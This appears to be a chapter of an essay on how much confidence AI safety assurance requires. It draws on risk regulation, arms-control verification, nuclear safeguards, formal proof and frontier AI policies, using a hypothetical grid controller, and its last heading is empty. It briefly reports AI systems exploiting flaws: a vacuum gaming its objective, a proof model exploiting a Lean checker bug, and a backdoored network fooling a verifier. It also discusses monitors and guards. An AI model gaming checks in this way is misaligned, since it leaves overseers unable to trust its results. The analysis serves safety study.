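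Bloomfield and Rushby's remedy is to rely on a simpler component. The grid operator could place a small conventional program, called a *guard*, between the AI controller and the switches to block any command that would overload a line. Engineers could develop the guard to a high integrity level because checking a command is much easier than choosing one. The guard would still depend on correct line capacities, so the operator's model uncertainty would remain.

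### Tolerable risk in Britain

Aviation's figure applies to each failure, whoever is on board. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's safety regulator, starts from the people at risk. It sorts a person's yearly risk of death into three bands:

| Band | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable, except in exceptional circumstances | above 1 in 1,000 | above 1 in 10,000 |
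| Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in a million | below 1 in a million |

In the middle band, a company must adopt every safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a measure would prevent one death every ten years and preventing a death is valued at £2 million, so the benefit is £200,000 a year. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the measure if it cost £400,000 a year. But if "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the company must pay for it.

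This combines a ceiling on individual risk with a weighing of costs, much like the two conditions that seemed best for the people in the blackout. A company must show that the risk is below the ceiling, list the further measures it could take, and justify each one it rejects. For an AI system, that list could reasonably include a second proof or a deeper audit.

HSE does not set how confident a company must be that its risk falls within a band. A company whose best estimate is one death in 20,000 a year may be well inside the tolerable band, or outside it if the true risk is three times higher. HSE sensibly expects companies to be cautious when they are uncertain, but leaves them to decide how cautious.

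HSE also has a limit for large accidents. In 2001 it proposed treating the risk from a single industrial activity as intolerable if the activity would cause an accident that kills 50 or more people more often than once in 5,000 years.

Bloomfield and Rushby stress that such limits are social and political choices that depend on who bears the risk and who benefits. Their examples include a judgement that death from an autonomous vehicle is 100 times less tolerable than death in an accident caused by a human driver. If that is right, aviation's method of setting a target won't transfer easily to AI, because a controller exactly as safe as the human operators it replaced could still be far too dangerous for the public to accept.

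### Arms control: catching a breach in time

Engineering standards mostly cover systems that don't try to deceive inspectors. But a government that has signed an arms treaty may be hiding missiles, and its rivals can never prove that it isn't. Negotiators have therefore asked instead whether those rivals would detect a significant breach in time to respond.

Allan Krass's 1985 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Verification: How Much Is Enough?*, concludes that the only workable standard is the ability to detect militarily significant violations in time for an appropriate response. Krass says that the question in his title has no general answer and that the parties have to negotiate one for each treaty.

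The standard lowers the confidence target by reducing the loss from a mistake. Suppose the grid operator had a monitor that, nine times out of ten, would catch a faulty controller early enough to limit the loss to 10 million. The average loss from acting on a false claim would fall from 990 million to 108 million, and the target would fall from 99% to about 91.5%. The lower target is justified only if the operator can respond to what the monitor detects. Similarly, a government gains little from discovering a secret missile programme early if it has no way to respond.

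Much of the American debate was about which violations matter. In the 1970s US governments required "adequate" verification. The Reagan administration replaced this with "effective" verification, which *The Verification Issue*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes as a stricter test that emphasized on-site inspection. Krass thought the dispute was really about military doctrine. People who asked for adequacy believed that small changes made no difference when both sides already had enormous arsenals, while people who asked for effectiveness saw value in even a marginal advantage. In terms of the grid example, the two sides argued about the evidence, but they disagreed about how large the loss would be.

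The argument was hard to settle with more evidence. Krass reports that the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations rated Soviet compliance with the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles as excellent, and that the Reagan administration emphatically rejected this judgement on the same evidence. The definitions later converged. In 1988 Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, told the Senate that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side its benefit, which is very nearly what "adequate" had meant.

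Negotiators also chose limits they could check. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), which advises the US Congress, SALT I limited launchers instead of missiles or warheads partly because of what each side could monitor. Satellites could photograph launchers, but counting warheads required inspectors on the ground, and the Soviet Union refused to admit them. A country could therefore be highly confident in a claim about launchers and still not know how many warheads it faced, which was what it most wanted to know.

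Krass also warns that an overly sensitive system produces many ambiguous signs, and the suspicion they cause can destroy the confidence that verification is meant to build. For verification purposes, he preferred total bans to numerical limits, because under a ban a single sighting is enough to establish a violation.

### Nuclear safeguards put numbers on it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, sets numerical targets for timely detection. It defines a *significant quantity* as roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for material in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched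 uranium. In planning inspections, the agency has traditionally used detection probabilities of 90%, 50% or 20%, with the highest for the most sensitive material, and a false-alarm rate of no more than 5%.

These figures determine how many containers an inspector opens. In a store of 200 containers, each holding 2 kilograms of plutonium, a government could take 8 kilograms by emptying four. If inspectors open a random fraction *f* of the containers, they miss each empty one with probability 1 − *f*, and miss all four with a probability of about (1 − *f*)⁴. For a 90% chance of detection, that probability can be at most 0.1, so inspectors must open about 44% of the containers, or 88. For a 50% chance, they need to open only 32. If the government instead removes 40 grams from every container, none will look empty, and inspectors need measurements precise enough to detect a 2% loss.

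A 90% detection probability means that an inspection has a 90% chance of finding a theft if there has been one. How confident an assessor can be that nothing is missing also depends on how likely a theft seemed beforehand. After a clean inspection, an assessor who had thought a theft 5% likely would be about 99.5% confident that there had been none, while one who had thought it 50% likely would be only about 91% confident. The agency can set the detection probability without saying which governments it distrusts, which is very useful diplomatically, but each government has to estimate for itself how likely a theft was before the inspection.

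Proposed AI treaties borrow from this. A 2025 draft treaty from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require monitoring of every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. The 16 chips serve as a significant quantity, and the deadline for detection is the time hidden chips would need to reach the banned size. An H100 running at about 40% of its rated speed performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, so 16 hidden chips would need about five years and a thousand would need about a month. Yearly inspections would therefore be frequent enough for the small cluster but nearly useless against the larger one, although the larger one uses far more electricity and is easier to find.

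The draft sets limits but does not specify how likely detection of a violation must be, which would have to depend on what the parties stand to lose. The approach also shares SALT's weakness. Chips and calculations can be counted, like launchers, but the parties care about what the finished model can do. If better algorithms make it possible to train a model with 10²³ calculations that once took 10²⁴, inspectors could verify full compliance with a limit that no longer protects anyone.

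### AI companies, standards and laws in late 2026

AI companies mostly set their limits on what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from an independent evaluator of AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve safety policies that companies had published by December 2025. A capability threshold describes an ability, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and a model that reaches it must have stronger safeguards. METR notes that most companies describe these abilities in words. xAI and Magic rely more on benchmark scores. For example, xAI's policy of August 2025 accepted a model that answered fewer than one in 20 forbidden queries. A pass mark like that makes the claim precise but doesn't specify how confident the company must be that the model meets it. One answer in 30 queries and 100 answers in 3,000 give the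 same rate, but the second result is much better evidence.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also defines the harm to be prevented, which includes any foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. California's 2025 law uses the same figures but counts serious injuries towards the 50. The British limit for large accidents also starts at 50 deaths, but it sets a maximum frequency of once in 5,000 years. A developer that adopted that frequency would need 99.98% confidence that its models would contribute to no such incident in the coming year. OpenAI's phrase "foreseeable and material" could require that level of confidence or a far lower one.

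Before releasing a model, OpenAI's staff run tests whose scores suggest whether it has reached a new tier of capability. They then consider other evidence, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model, and reach a "holistic judgment". If the model has reached the tier, they assess whether the safeguards reduce the risk to "acceptable levels", with "appropriate safety margins". The company also estimates the severity and probability of several kinds of harm, but its rules for accepting risk don't set a maximum probability or a required level of confidence.

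OpenAI comes closest to a confidence requirement when it treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it cannot rule this out, as it has done even without direct evidence of a crossing. This rightly puts the burden of proof on showing that the model is below the threshold. How much evidence that takes depends on the confidence required. A company that accepts 90% confidence will release models that a company requiring 99.9% would hold back.

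A threshold could instead limit risk directly. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed this in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), giving the example that a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They thought risk thresholds were more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably, so they advised companies to use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, and to base most decisions on the capability thresholds. This seems reasonable while risk estimates are poor, but it makes the one number a critic could dispute less prominent.

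Regulation so far calls for companies to set thresholds but lets them choose the numbers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to defining measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. California requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. Both regimes also specify exact amounts of computing, 10²⁵ calculations in Europe and 10²⁶ in California, but only to determine whom the rules cover.

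*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four assurance levels to calibrate and communicate confidence in an auditor's conclusions. It recommends the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI in general, and the next level as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Like aviation's software levels, these levels prescribe work and access without giving percentages, but they lack the long record that makes aviation's levels credible. The paper also proposes that an audit list the conditions under which its findings hold, and that the findings lapse automatically when a key condition is no longer met, a rule that would be worth copying in any standard.

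The US government may have its own standards, but outsiders cannot check them. Defense One (2026) reports that a presidential order in June set up a classified process for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models". The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, says that the White House has also refused to publish the framework it uses to review new models, and that these reviews amount to licensing. If the framework requires a particular level of confidence, only the government and perhaps the companies know what it is.

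In early 2025, Barrett and colleagues found that frontier AI had no counterpart to DO-178C, so developers had to decide for themselves how much assurance was enough. Since then, governments and companies have added published thresholds, audits and deadlines, but the published rules still set no required level of confidence.

The next chance to change this is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document that calls for internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team and an outside auditor to each check that the controls work, and a board committee to oversee the work. The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards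 for their technical controls by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

An auditor assessing whether a control is "working" needs to know what failure rate is allowed and how confident to be that the control meets it. Without those figures, a monitor that misses one dangerous action in ten could count as working, as could one that misses one in 10,000. The companies could borrow the form of IEC 61508's rule for hardware for their January standards and require, say, 90% confidence that a monitor misses no more than one dangerous action in 1,000. They would then have to produce evidence to justify that confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby think that the tests now commonly used, such as random testing and red-teaming, in which people try to make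 a model misbehave, provide very low confidence, so a company that wrote such a standard honestly might find that its own models failed it.

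## What a formal proof leaves uncertain

Tests reveal failures only in the situations somebody tries. The grid vendor's proof covers every command the controller could give in the vendor's model of the grid, which appeals to an operator with a 99% target, but such a proof is always conditional. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the general form of a verification theorem: if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the system's behaviour satisfies certain requirements.

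### Where a correct-looking proof can fail

The specification may omit something. In 1979 the computer scientist Michael Rabin proved that anyone with an efficient way to break his encryption system would also have an efficient way to factor very large numbers, which cryptographers assumed to be infeasible. Luke Muehlhauser's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (MIRI, 2013) recounts how Ron Rivest, another cryptographer, then pointed out that the system is much easier to break for an attacker who can trick the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice. Rabin's theorem was true, but his definition of security had left that attacker out. An AI system may also exploit such a gap itself. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that must clean up as much dirt as possible, and does so by dumping its dirt on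 the floor and cleaning it up again.

The world model, which describes the system's surroundings, may be wrong from the start or become wrong once the system is in use. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, mention that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them. A proof based on the old way of driving would then no longer apply.

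The running code or hardware may differ from its description in the proof. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a proof that a program cannot change a particular memory cell. The program could still change that cell with a "rowhammer" attack, in which it rapidly changes the cells on either side and the electromagnetic disturbance changes the protected cell, even though the program never writes to it.

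The checking tool may have a fault. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau et al., 2020) reported that developers had found an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, the proof checker that the vancomycin team used, now called Rocq. Even so, a program checks proofs far better than a tired reader does. MIRI describes a digital signature scheme that its designers "proved" secure in 2007, in a four-page proof that contained an error. Other researchers easily broke the scheme in 2009.

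Finally, an axiom may be false. Rabin concluded that his system was secure by assuming, without proof, that factoring is hard. A large enough quantum computer would make factoring easy.

The length of a formal proof adds little to this list. An informal argument with 10,000 steps, each 99.99% likely to be right, has a 37% chance of being right throughout if the errors are independent. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in a 2005 message that MIRI quotes that a formal proof of 10,000 steps is as reliable as one of ten steps, provided the axioms are consistent. The steps are not independent sources of failure, because the same small checker examines them all.

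On the grid, the failures might look like this:

| What fails | Example on the grid | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The controller never overloads a line, but it cuts off a hospital | Control-room staff reading the specification |
| World model | A line carries less in a heatwave than the model assumes | Measurements on the real lines |
| Running code or hardware | The vendor updates the controller after the proof, or a switch responds late | Comparing the installed software with the proved version, and testing the switches |
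| Checking tool | The checker accepts a faulty step | A second checker that other people wrote |
| Axioms | The proof takes a solver's result about the neural network for granted, and the solver was wrong | Listing every axiom and asking for the evidence |

A specification failure differs from the others because the operator's claim can still be true. If the controller cuts off a hospital without overloading a line, the claim about overloads holds, but switching the controller on was still a bad decision. The operator's payoff table did not include that outcome.

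### How verified software has failed in practice

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three distributed systems, which run on several computers that have to keep their data consistent. The systems' designers had proved important parts of them correct, but the study found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The proof for one system, Chapar, assumed that the network never delivers the same message twice. The real network could, and the data then became inconsistent.

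The team found sixteen bugs in three systems, but this count doesn't give a failure rate because they were deliberately looking for bugs. Their more useful result was finding none in the protocols that the designers had proved correct, since ordinary distributed systems regularly have protocol bugs. The proofs had worked, and the bugs they did find were mostly where verified code connected to everything outside it.

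Compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a processor, allow a more direct comparison. Xuejun Yang and colleagues wrote a tool that generates random C programs, translated each program with several compilers, and ran the results. If two versions gave different answers, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years the team found more than 325 new bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, both very widely used. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) also covers CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof. The team found errors in CompCert, but in parts the proof did not cover. For example, it produced instructions containing numbers too large for a 16-bit field, because its formal description of the processor left out the limit. The team spent about six years of processor time testing the version then under development and found no program that it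 translated wrongly. CompCert was the only compiler they tested for which this was true.

Trying to prove code correct also uncovers bugs. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, reported in 2009 that they had found 160 bugs in the code, 16 during testing and early use and 144 while trying to prove it correct. The proof did not cover the compiler or the hardware.

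How much a formal proof reduces overall risk depends on how much of that risk comes from the code. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) uses the example of the Perseverance rover, whose engineers verified parts of its landing software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes some 20% of the failure risk to software. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%, which is a worthwhile improvement but doesn't guarantee a landing.

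Tools that verify neural networks can certify false claims. One cause is rounding. Computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits, so adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Dániel Zombori and colleagues built this kind of sum into networks, and a leading verifier certified them as robust when they were not. They also used it to hide a backdoor in a network that reads handwritten digits. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found inputs that contradicted a verifier's certificates for an ordinary trained network, which showed that the problem can occur without sabotage. *SoundnessBench* (2025) tests verifiers on networks trained to have known failures that are hidden from simple searches, and it caught established verifiers declaring such networks safe.

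Rounding error matters to the operator because the vendor's controller is a neural network. A verifier can solve this problem by allowing for the largest possible rounding error, and the operator should ask whether the vendor's verifier does so.

Faults in the tools become more worrying when AI systems write the proofs. A person is unlikely to stumble on an obscure bug in a proof checker, but training rewards a model for any proof the checker accepts. One such bug affected results that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025. The software around Lean, a popular proof checker, let incomplete proofs through without a warning, and a small version of DeepSeek's proof-writing model exploited this bug. DeepSeek therefore credited it with solving 13 competition problems that a version almost a hundred times larger could not. The bug was not in Lean's core, which does the actual checking, so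 running the finished proofs through the core again would have shown that they were incomplete.

A proof checker cannot detect when a formal statement is correct but is not the one people intended. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) examined a standard collection of 488 competition problems that researchers had translated into formal language to test AI provers, and found that the formal and ordinary versions of more than half did not match. In November 2025 an AI system called Aristotle produced a Lean proof for a question by the mathematician Paul Erdős about writing large numbers as sums of powers. The formal statement counted 1 as a power, which made the problem much easier than an earlier version that excluded 1. Aristotle's proof was valid, but it solved the easier version. If specialists get this wrong for problems that fit in two lines, the operator should expect mistakes in a specification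 for a power grid.

### The guaranteed safe AI programme

Dalrymple and colleagues want to bring this kind of verification to powerful AI systems. Their starting point is that testing can't rule out failures that testers do not find. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, they note, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day. A *guaranteed safe* system, as they define it, comes with a quantitative guarantee that depends on three components:

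- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, including how uncertain that description is.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. It should reflect the risks society is willing to take, ideally after public deliberation.
- A *verifier* checks the system against the specification, using the world model, and produces a certificate that others can audit.

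The guarantee can be weaker than a proof that nothing will go wrong. It may be an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes reliable as the verifier does more computing. The AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect.

The paper ranks the options for each component. For world models, level 0 is having none, level 3 is a model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model because the specification holds in every possible world. Specifications run from level 0 to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. Verifiers run from level 0 to level 10. Level 1 is ad hoc testing, level 9 is a proof or a sound limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 requires a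 proof short enough for people to read.

The grid vendor has a level 9 verifier. Its specification is probably level 3, a handwritten rule about one limited property, and its world model is level 3 if independent engineers have audited it. The operator's remaining doubt is mostly about the world model and the specification, so a shorter or more elegant proof would barely reduce it.

Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This improvement is good evidence for mathematical models, but bridge designers mostly achieved it with calculations and generous safety margins rather than formal proofs.

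### The charge of false certainty

Dickson mainly objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while AI systems act in a world we can describe only roughly. An engineer who models a bridge estimates how likely it is to fail, but Dickson accuses the programme's supporters of promising failure rates of zero. He also asks how anyone can tell that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes.

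Dalrymple and colleagues had partly anticipated this. Every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, they argue, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. The model should also include its own uncertainty. In their simplest example, the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, so a proof covering *n* steps should hold in reality with a probability of at least

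(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the grid model has a one in 100,000 chance of going wrong in any given hour. The guarantee then has a 99.8% chance of holding for a week, but only a 91.6% chance of holding for a year (8,760 hours). Reaching 99% for the year would require an hourly chance of error below about one in 870,000.

They suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. That helps only if somebody learns something new between verifications. An operator who renews the proof every week against the same model still has 91.6% for the year. Some errors are also present from the start rather than accumulating by the hour. If somebody typed in the wrong capacity for a line, even a one-week proof may be worthless.

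Another of their arguments is less convincing. They reason that an AI system would need an accurate understanding of the world to carry out complicated, dangerous plans, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But a safety proof has to cover every route an attack could take, while someone planning an attack needs to understand only one that works.

Nora Ammann, who helped coordinate the paper, wrote a fuller reply in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. It calls the choice between 100% certainty and mere estimates a "false dichotomy" and says the programme doesn't promise "100% safety". A model can correctly state that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Likewise, the grid model could assume that a line can carry at least 400 megawatts when engineers believe it can carry about 430. The controller would sometimes refuse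 a harmless command, but the proof would still hold if the estimate were moderately wrong. A model that allows for everything that can happen, and probably some things that can't, is called a *sound overapproximation*.

This is the best answer to Dickson. Someone still has to find out whether the line can carry 400 megawatts on the hottest day of the year, which no theorem can establish, but that is much easier than working out how the whole grid will behave.

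The two sides also disagree about how far the method extends. Dickson doubts that anyone could prove a DNA sequence harmless, since that would mean simulating a human body of some 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Ammann replies that showing that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell would be enough to show that it can't infect people. This test would err on the side of caution and wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even this kind of biology is wildly beyond the state of the art. The specification would also still be incomplete, because a sequence might do harm without infecting anyone, for instance by producing a toxin.

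Power grids are a more favourable case for formal proof. Ammann lists them among the good fits because engineers understand them well, but considers chatbots a poor fit because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended conversation.

The programme also includes defences in case the model is wrong. A monitor compares what happens with what the model predicted, and hands control to a simpler backup system if they diverge. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* objected that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That would be a fair objection to an unconditional guarantee, but this one depends on the model being accurate, so the operator should keep checking that it is. The check only helps if the monitor detects a divergence in time.

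One design makes this easier to prove. Instead of verifying that the AI controller is safe indefinitely, engineers verify that a simple backup controller could always recover from wherever the AI controller is about to take the system. On the grid, the check before each command would go as follows:

1. Predict the state of the grid after the AI controller's next two commands.
2. Check that the backup controller could bring every line back within its limits from there.
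3. If it could, let the next command through. Otherwise, switch to the backup now, while recovery is still possible.

The verifier then needs to check only two steps ahead. As with a guard that blocks unsafe commands, assurance now depends mostly on a simpler program, but the model of the grid still has to be right.

A formal proof leaves uncertain whether the machine in use matches the one it describes. Cryptographic signatures can show that nobody has altered the software. It is harder to show that the hardware has no defects or hidden changes, and Ammann acknowledges that users would have to be able to trust the hardware.

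Muehlhauser makes many of Dickson's points but recommends proof anyway. He summarises MIRI's position on very advanced AI as "If we prove it correct, it might work," and adds that without a proof it definitely won't. The second half is too strong for most systems, since much unproved software works. But someone can reject the phrase "provably safe" and still want the proof, and by 2025 this view was close to common. In *The Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda that drew on more than 100 conference participants, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) describe formal verification as a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions". They add that existing methods could not yet give strong assurance about how frontier AI systems behave.

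### What has come of it

The largest attempt to build guaranteed safe AI is a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple founded the programme and Ammann now directs it. The original plan was to show AI working under mathematical guarantees in settings like power grids, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

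Two parts of that plan have since changed. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said the agency had stopped a competition to fund specialised machine-learning research because general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that £18 million moved from that work to tools for modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

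ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page adds that the agency cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Existing projects continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains. The agency explained that powerful AI had become openly available sooner than it expected, so demonstrating a safer way to deploy it would achieve less. The grid operator will therefore have less evidence that the method works on physical systems, though the cancellation doesn't show that it fails on them.

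Cybersecurity is a sensible place to concentrate because the world model can be much simpler when the surroundings are mostly other software. There is also a precedent in a project for DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which engineers rebuilt the software of an unmanned helicopter using seL4 and other verified components. Professional hackers who already had access to part of the helicopter's computer system then tried for six weeks to take control of it and failed.

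According to the new thesis, the tools will store only theorems that are true, "modulo the proof checker and its axioms". Once AI systems can produce proofs in bulk, Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. The remaining work is therefore the same work that went wrong in the competition problems and the Erdős question. The ARIA programme is funding tools to help with this, for instance by generating surprising cases that a draft specification allows.

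### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some critics think that verifying advanced AI is impossible in principle. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that we can at best get "Safer AI", never 100% safe AI, and that this is not enough when human survival is at stake. He grants that people can fully verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe, but his main case is a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

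No proof about the physical world brings confidence to 100%, but nothing else does either, including a decision not to build the system. Arguments from mathematical logic look like a more serious problem for formal proof because they seem to show that proof is impossible for some systems.

*Rice's theorem* (1953) shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether what it does has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. This applies to safety because any program can be put inside a controller that runs the program without giving it access to the switches, and overloads a line if the program ever finishes. The controller is unsafe exactly when the program finishes. A perfect safety checker could therefore tell whether any given program will ever finish, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do.

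The theorem rules out a checker that handles every program, always answers yes or no, and is always right. Real verifiers stay correct by handling only a restricted class of programs or by sometimes answering "don't know", which an operator can treat as a refusal. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, observes in a reply to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary software because they can design systems to be verifiable.

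Many neural networks already belong to such a class. A common type consists of units that are either off or pass their input on unchanged. For each combination of units that are on and off, the whole network reduces to linear arithmetic, which a solver can check completely. With *N* units there are at most 2ᴺ combinations, so the procedure always finishes, but checking them one by one can take far too long. Even 300 units allow more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. Practical verifiers succeed by ruling out huge numbers of combinations at once.

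Another commenter in the same discussion raised a problem that designing for verification doesn't solve, which is how to specify that a program never happens to trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere else on the internet. Each message the program sends might be harmless on its own. Even a perfect checker wouldn't solve this problem, because the difficulty is in writing down the requirement.

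Gödel's first incompleteness theorem (1931) shows that if a set of axioms is consistent, covers basic arithmetic and can be listed by a computer, some true statements about numbers can't be proved from it. The theorem gives no reason to think that "this controller never overloads a line in the model" is one of those statements. A proof can settle any question about a fixed number of steps, such as whether the controller gives an unsafe command in the next thousand, by writing out the whole calculation.

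Omohundro makes the opposite mistake. He argues that, by Gödel's *completeness* theorem, every safety property that really holds has a formal proof. But the theorem guarantees a proof only for statements that are true under all interpretations of the axioms, which is a stronger condition than being true. Consistent axioms would make a controller perfectly safe if it searched through all their consequences and overloaded a line only if it found a contradiction. But a proof of its safety from those axioms would amount to a proof that they are consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The example refutes Omohundro's general claim, but it needn't worry the grid operator, because nobody would build such a controller and stronger axioms would prove it safe.

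The second theorem does matter for systems that redesign themselves. Russell and colleagues point out that a powerful formal system cannot, in the obvious way, establish the accuracy of another system like itself. An AI would face this limit if it tried to prove that a successor with the same axioms reasons correctly. It could still prove particular facts about what the successor does, or have the successor's outputs checked one at a time.

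### Hasan's incompleteness result

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every case in which an AI system complies with a policy. This limit would affect ordinary verification too.

Hasan writes each case as a string of bits, *x*, containing an input, the system's output and the policy. *P(x)* means that the output complies with the policy. The string's *Kolmogorov complexity*, *K(x)*, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity.

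The theorem is that, for any sound set of axioms whose proofs a computer can list, there is a size beyond which no statement of this form has a proof:

*P(x)* and *K(x)* > *n*

Suppose there were such a proof for *n* = 1,000,000. A program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one of this form, and print the *x* it mentions. The program's fixed instructions might take 10,000 bits, and specifying *n* would take about 20 more. So roughly 10,020 bits would be enough to print a string that supposedly needs more than a million. Sound axioms can't prove a falsehood, so the proof can't exist.

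This argument is correct, but it doesn't depend on compliance. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that there is just such a limit on the complexity a formal system can prove, and joining an unprovable statement with any other produces another unprovable statement.

Hasan then draws the corollary that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case whose complexity exceeds a given bound. This does not follow, because a verifier does not have to prove that a case is complex in order to prove that it complies.

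A policy that every output satisfies is a counterexample to the corollary. One short proof shows that every string complies, including infinitely many of enormous complexity. The policy also meets Hasan's only condition, that a large enough share of strings comply. The theorem remains true for this policy because the complexity of those strings is still unprovable, but the verifier certifies that they all comply.

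The same is true of more realistic policies. Suppose a policy forbids commands that would overload any line in the vendor's model, and a calculation that always finishes can check whether a command complies. Every compliant command then has a proof, which is the calculation written out, however complicated the weather and demand data are. Some policies do lead to cases without a proof, such as a policy requiring that a program in the output never finishes. But this follows from Turing's result, not from the complexity of the case.

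Hasan advises having AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each output. This is good advice because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. But the corollary is a poor reason to follow it, because if a compliant case had no proof from the verifier's axioms, the AI system would have nothing to attach.

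## Estimating the chance that the argument itself is wrong

The grid operator knows where the vendor's proof could fail, but still has no figure to compare with the 99% target. Suppose the vendor estimates that, if the proof and everything it relies on are right, the chance of an overload during the year is one in a million, mostly from random hardware faults.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why the operator can't simply subtract that from 100%. An expert who calculates the chance of a disaster is really giving the chance *if the expert's argument is sound*. The argument is either sound or unsound, and the disaster could happen in both cases, so its full probability has two parts:

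P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if unsound) × P(unsound)

A report might put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does, the possibility of a flaw alone contributes a one in a million chance of catastrophe, a thousand times the report's figure. A proof that the catastrophe is impossible would not help much, because it would remove only the risk that applies when the argument is sound.

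The correction matters when the argument's own figure is tiny. Adding a thousandth of a percentage point to a 10% risk makes no practical difference. Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flawed argument is as likely to have overstated the risk as understated it. But a risk estimated at one in a billion could hardly be lower, so nearly any mistake in such a figure means that the true risk is higher.

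### Theory, model and calculation

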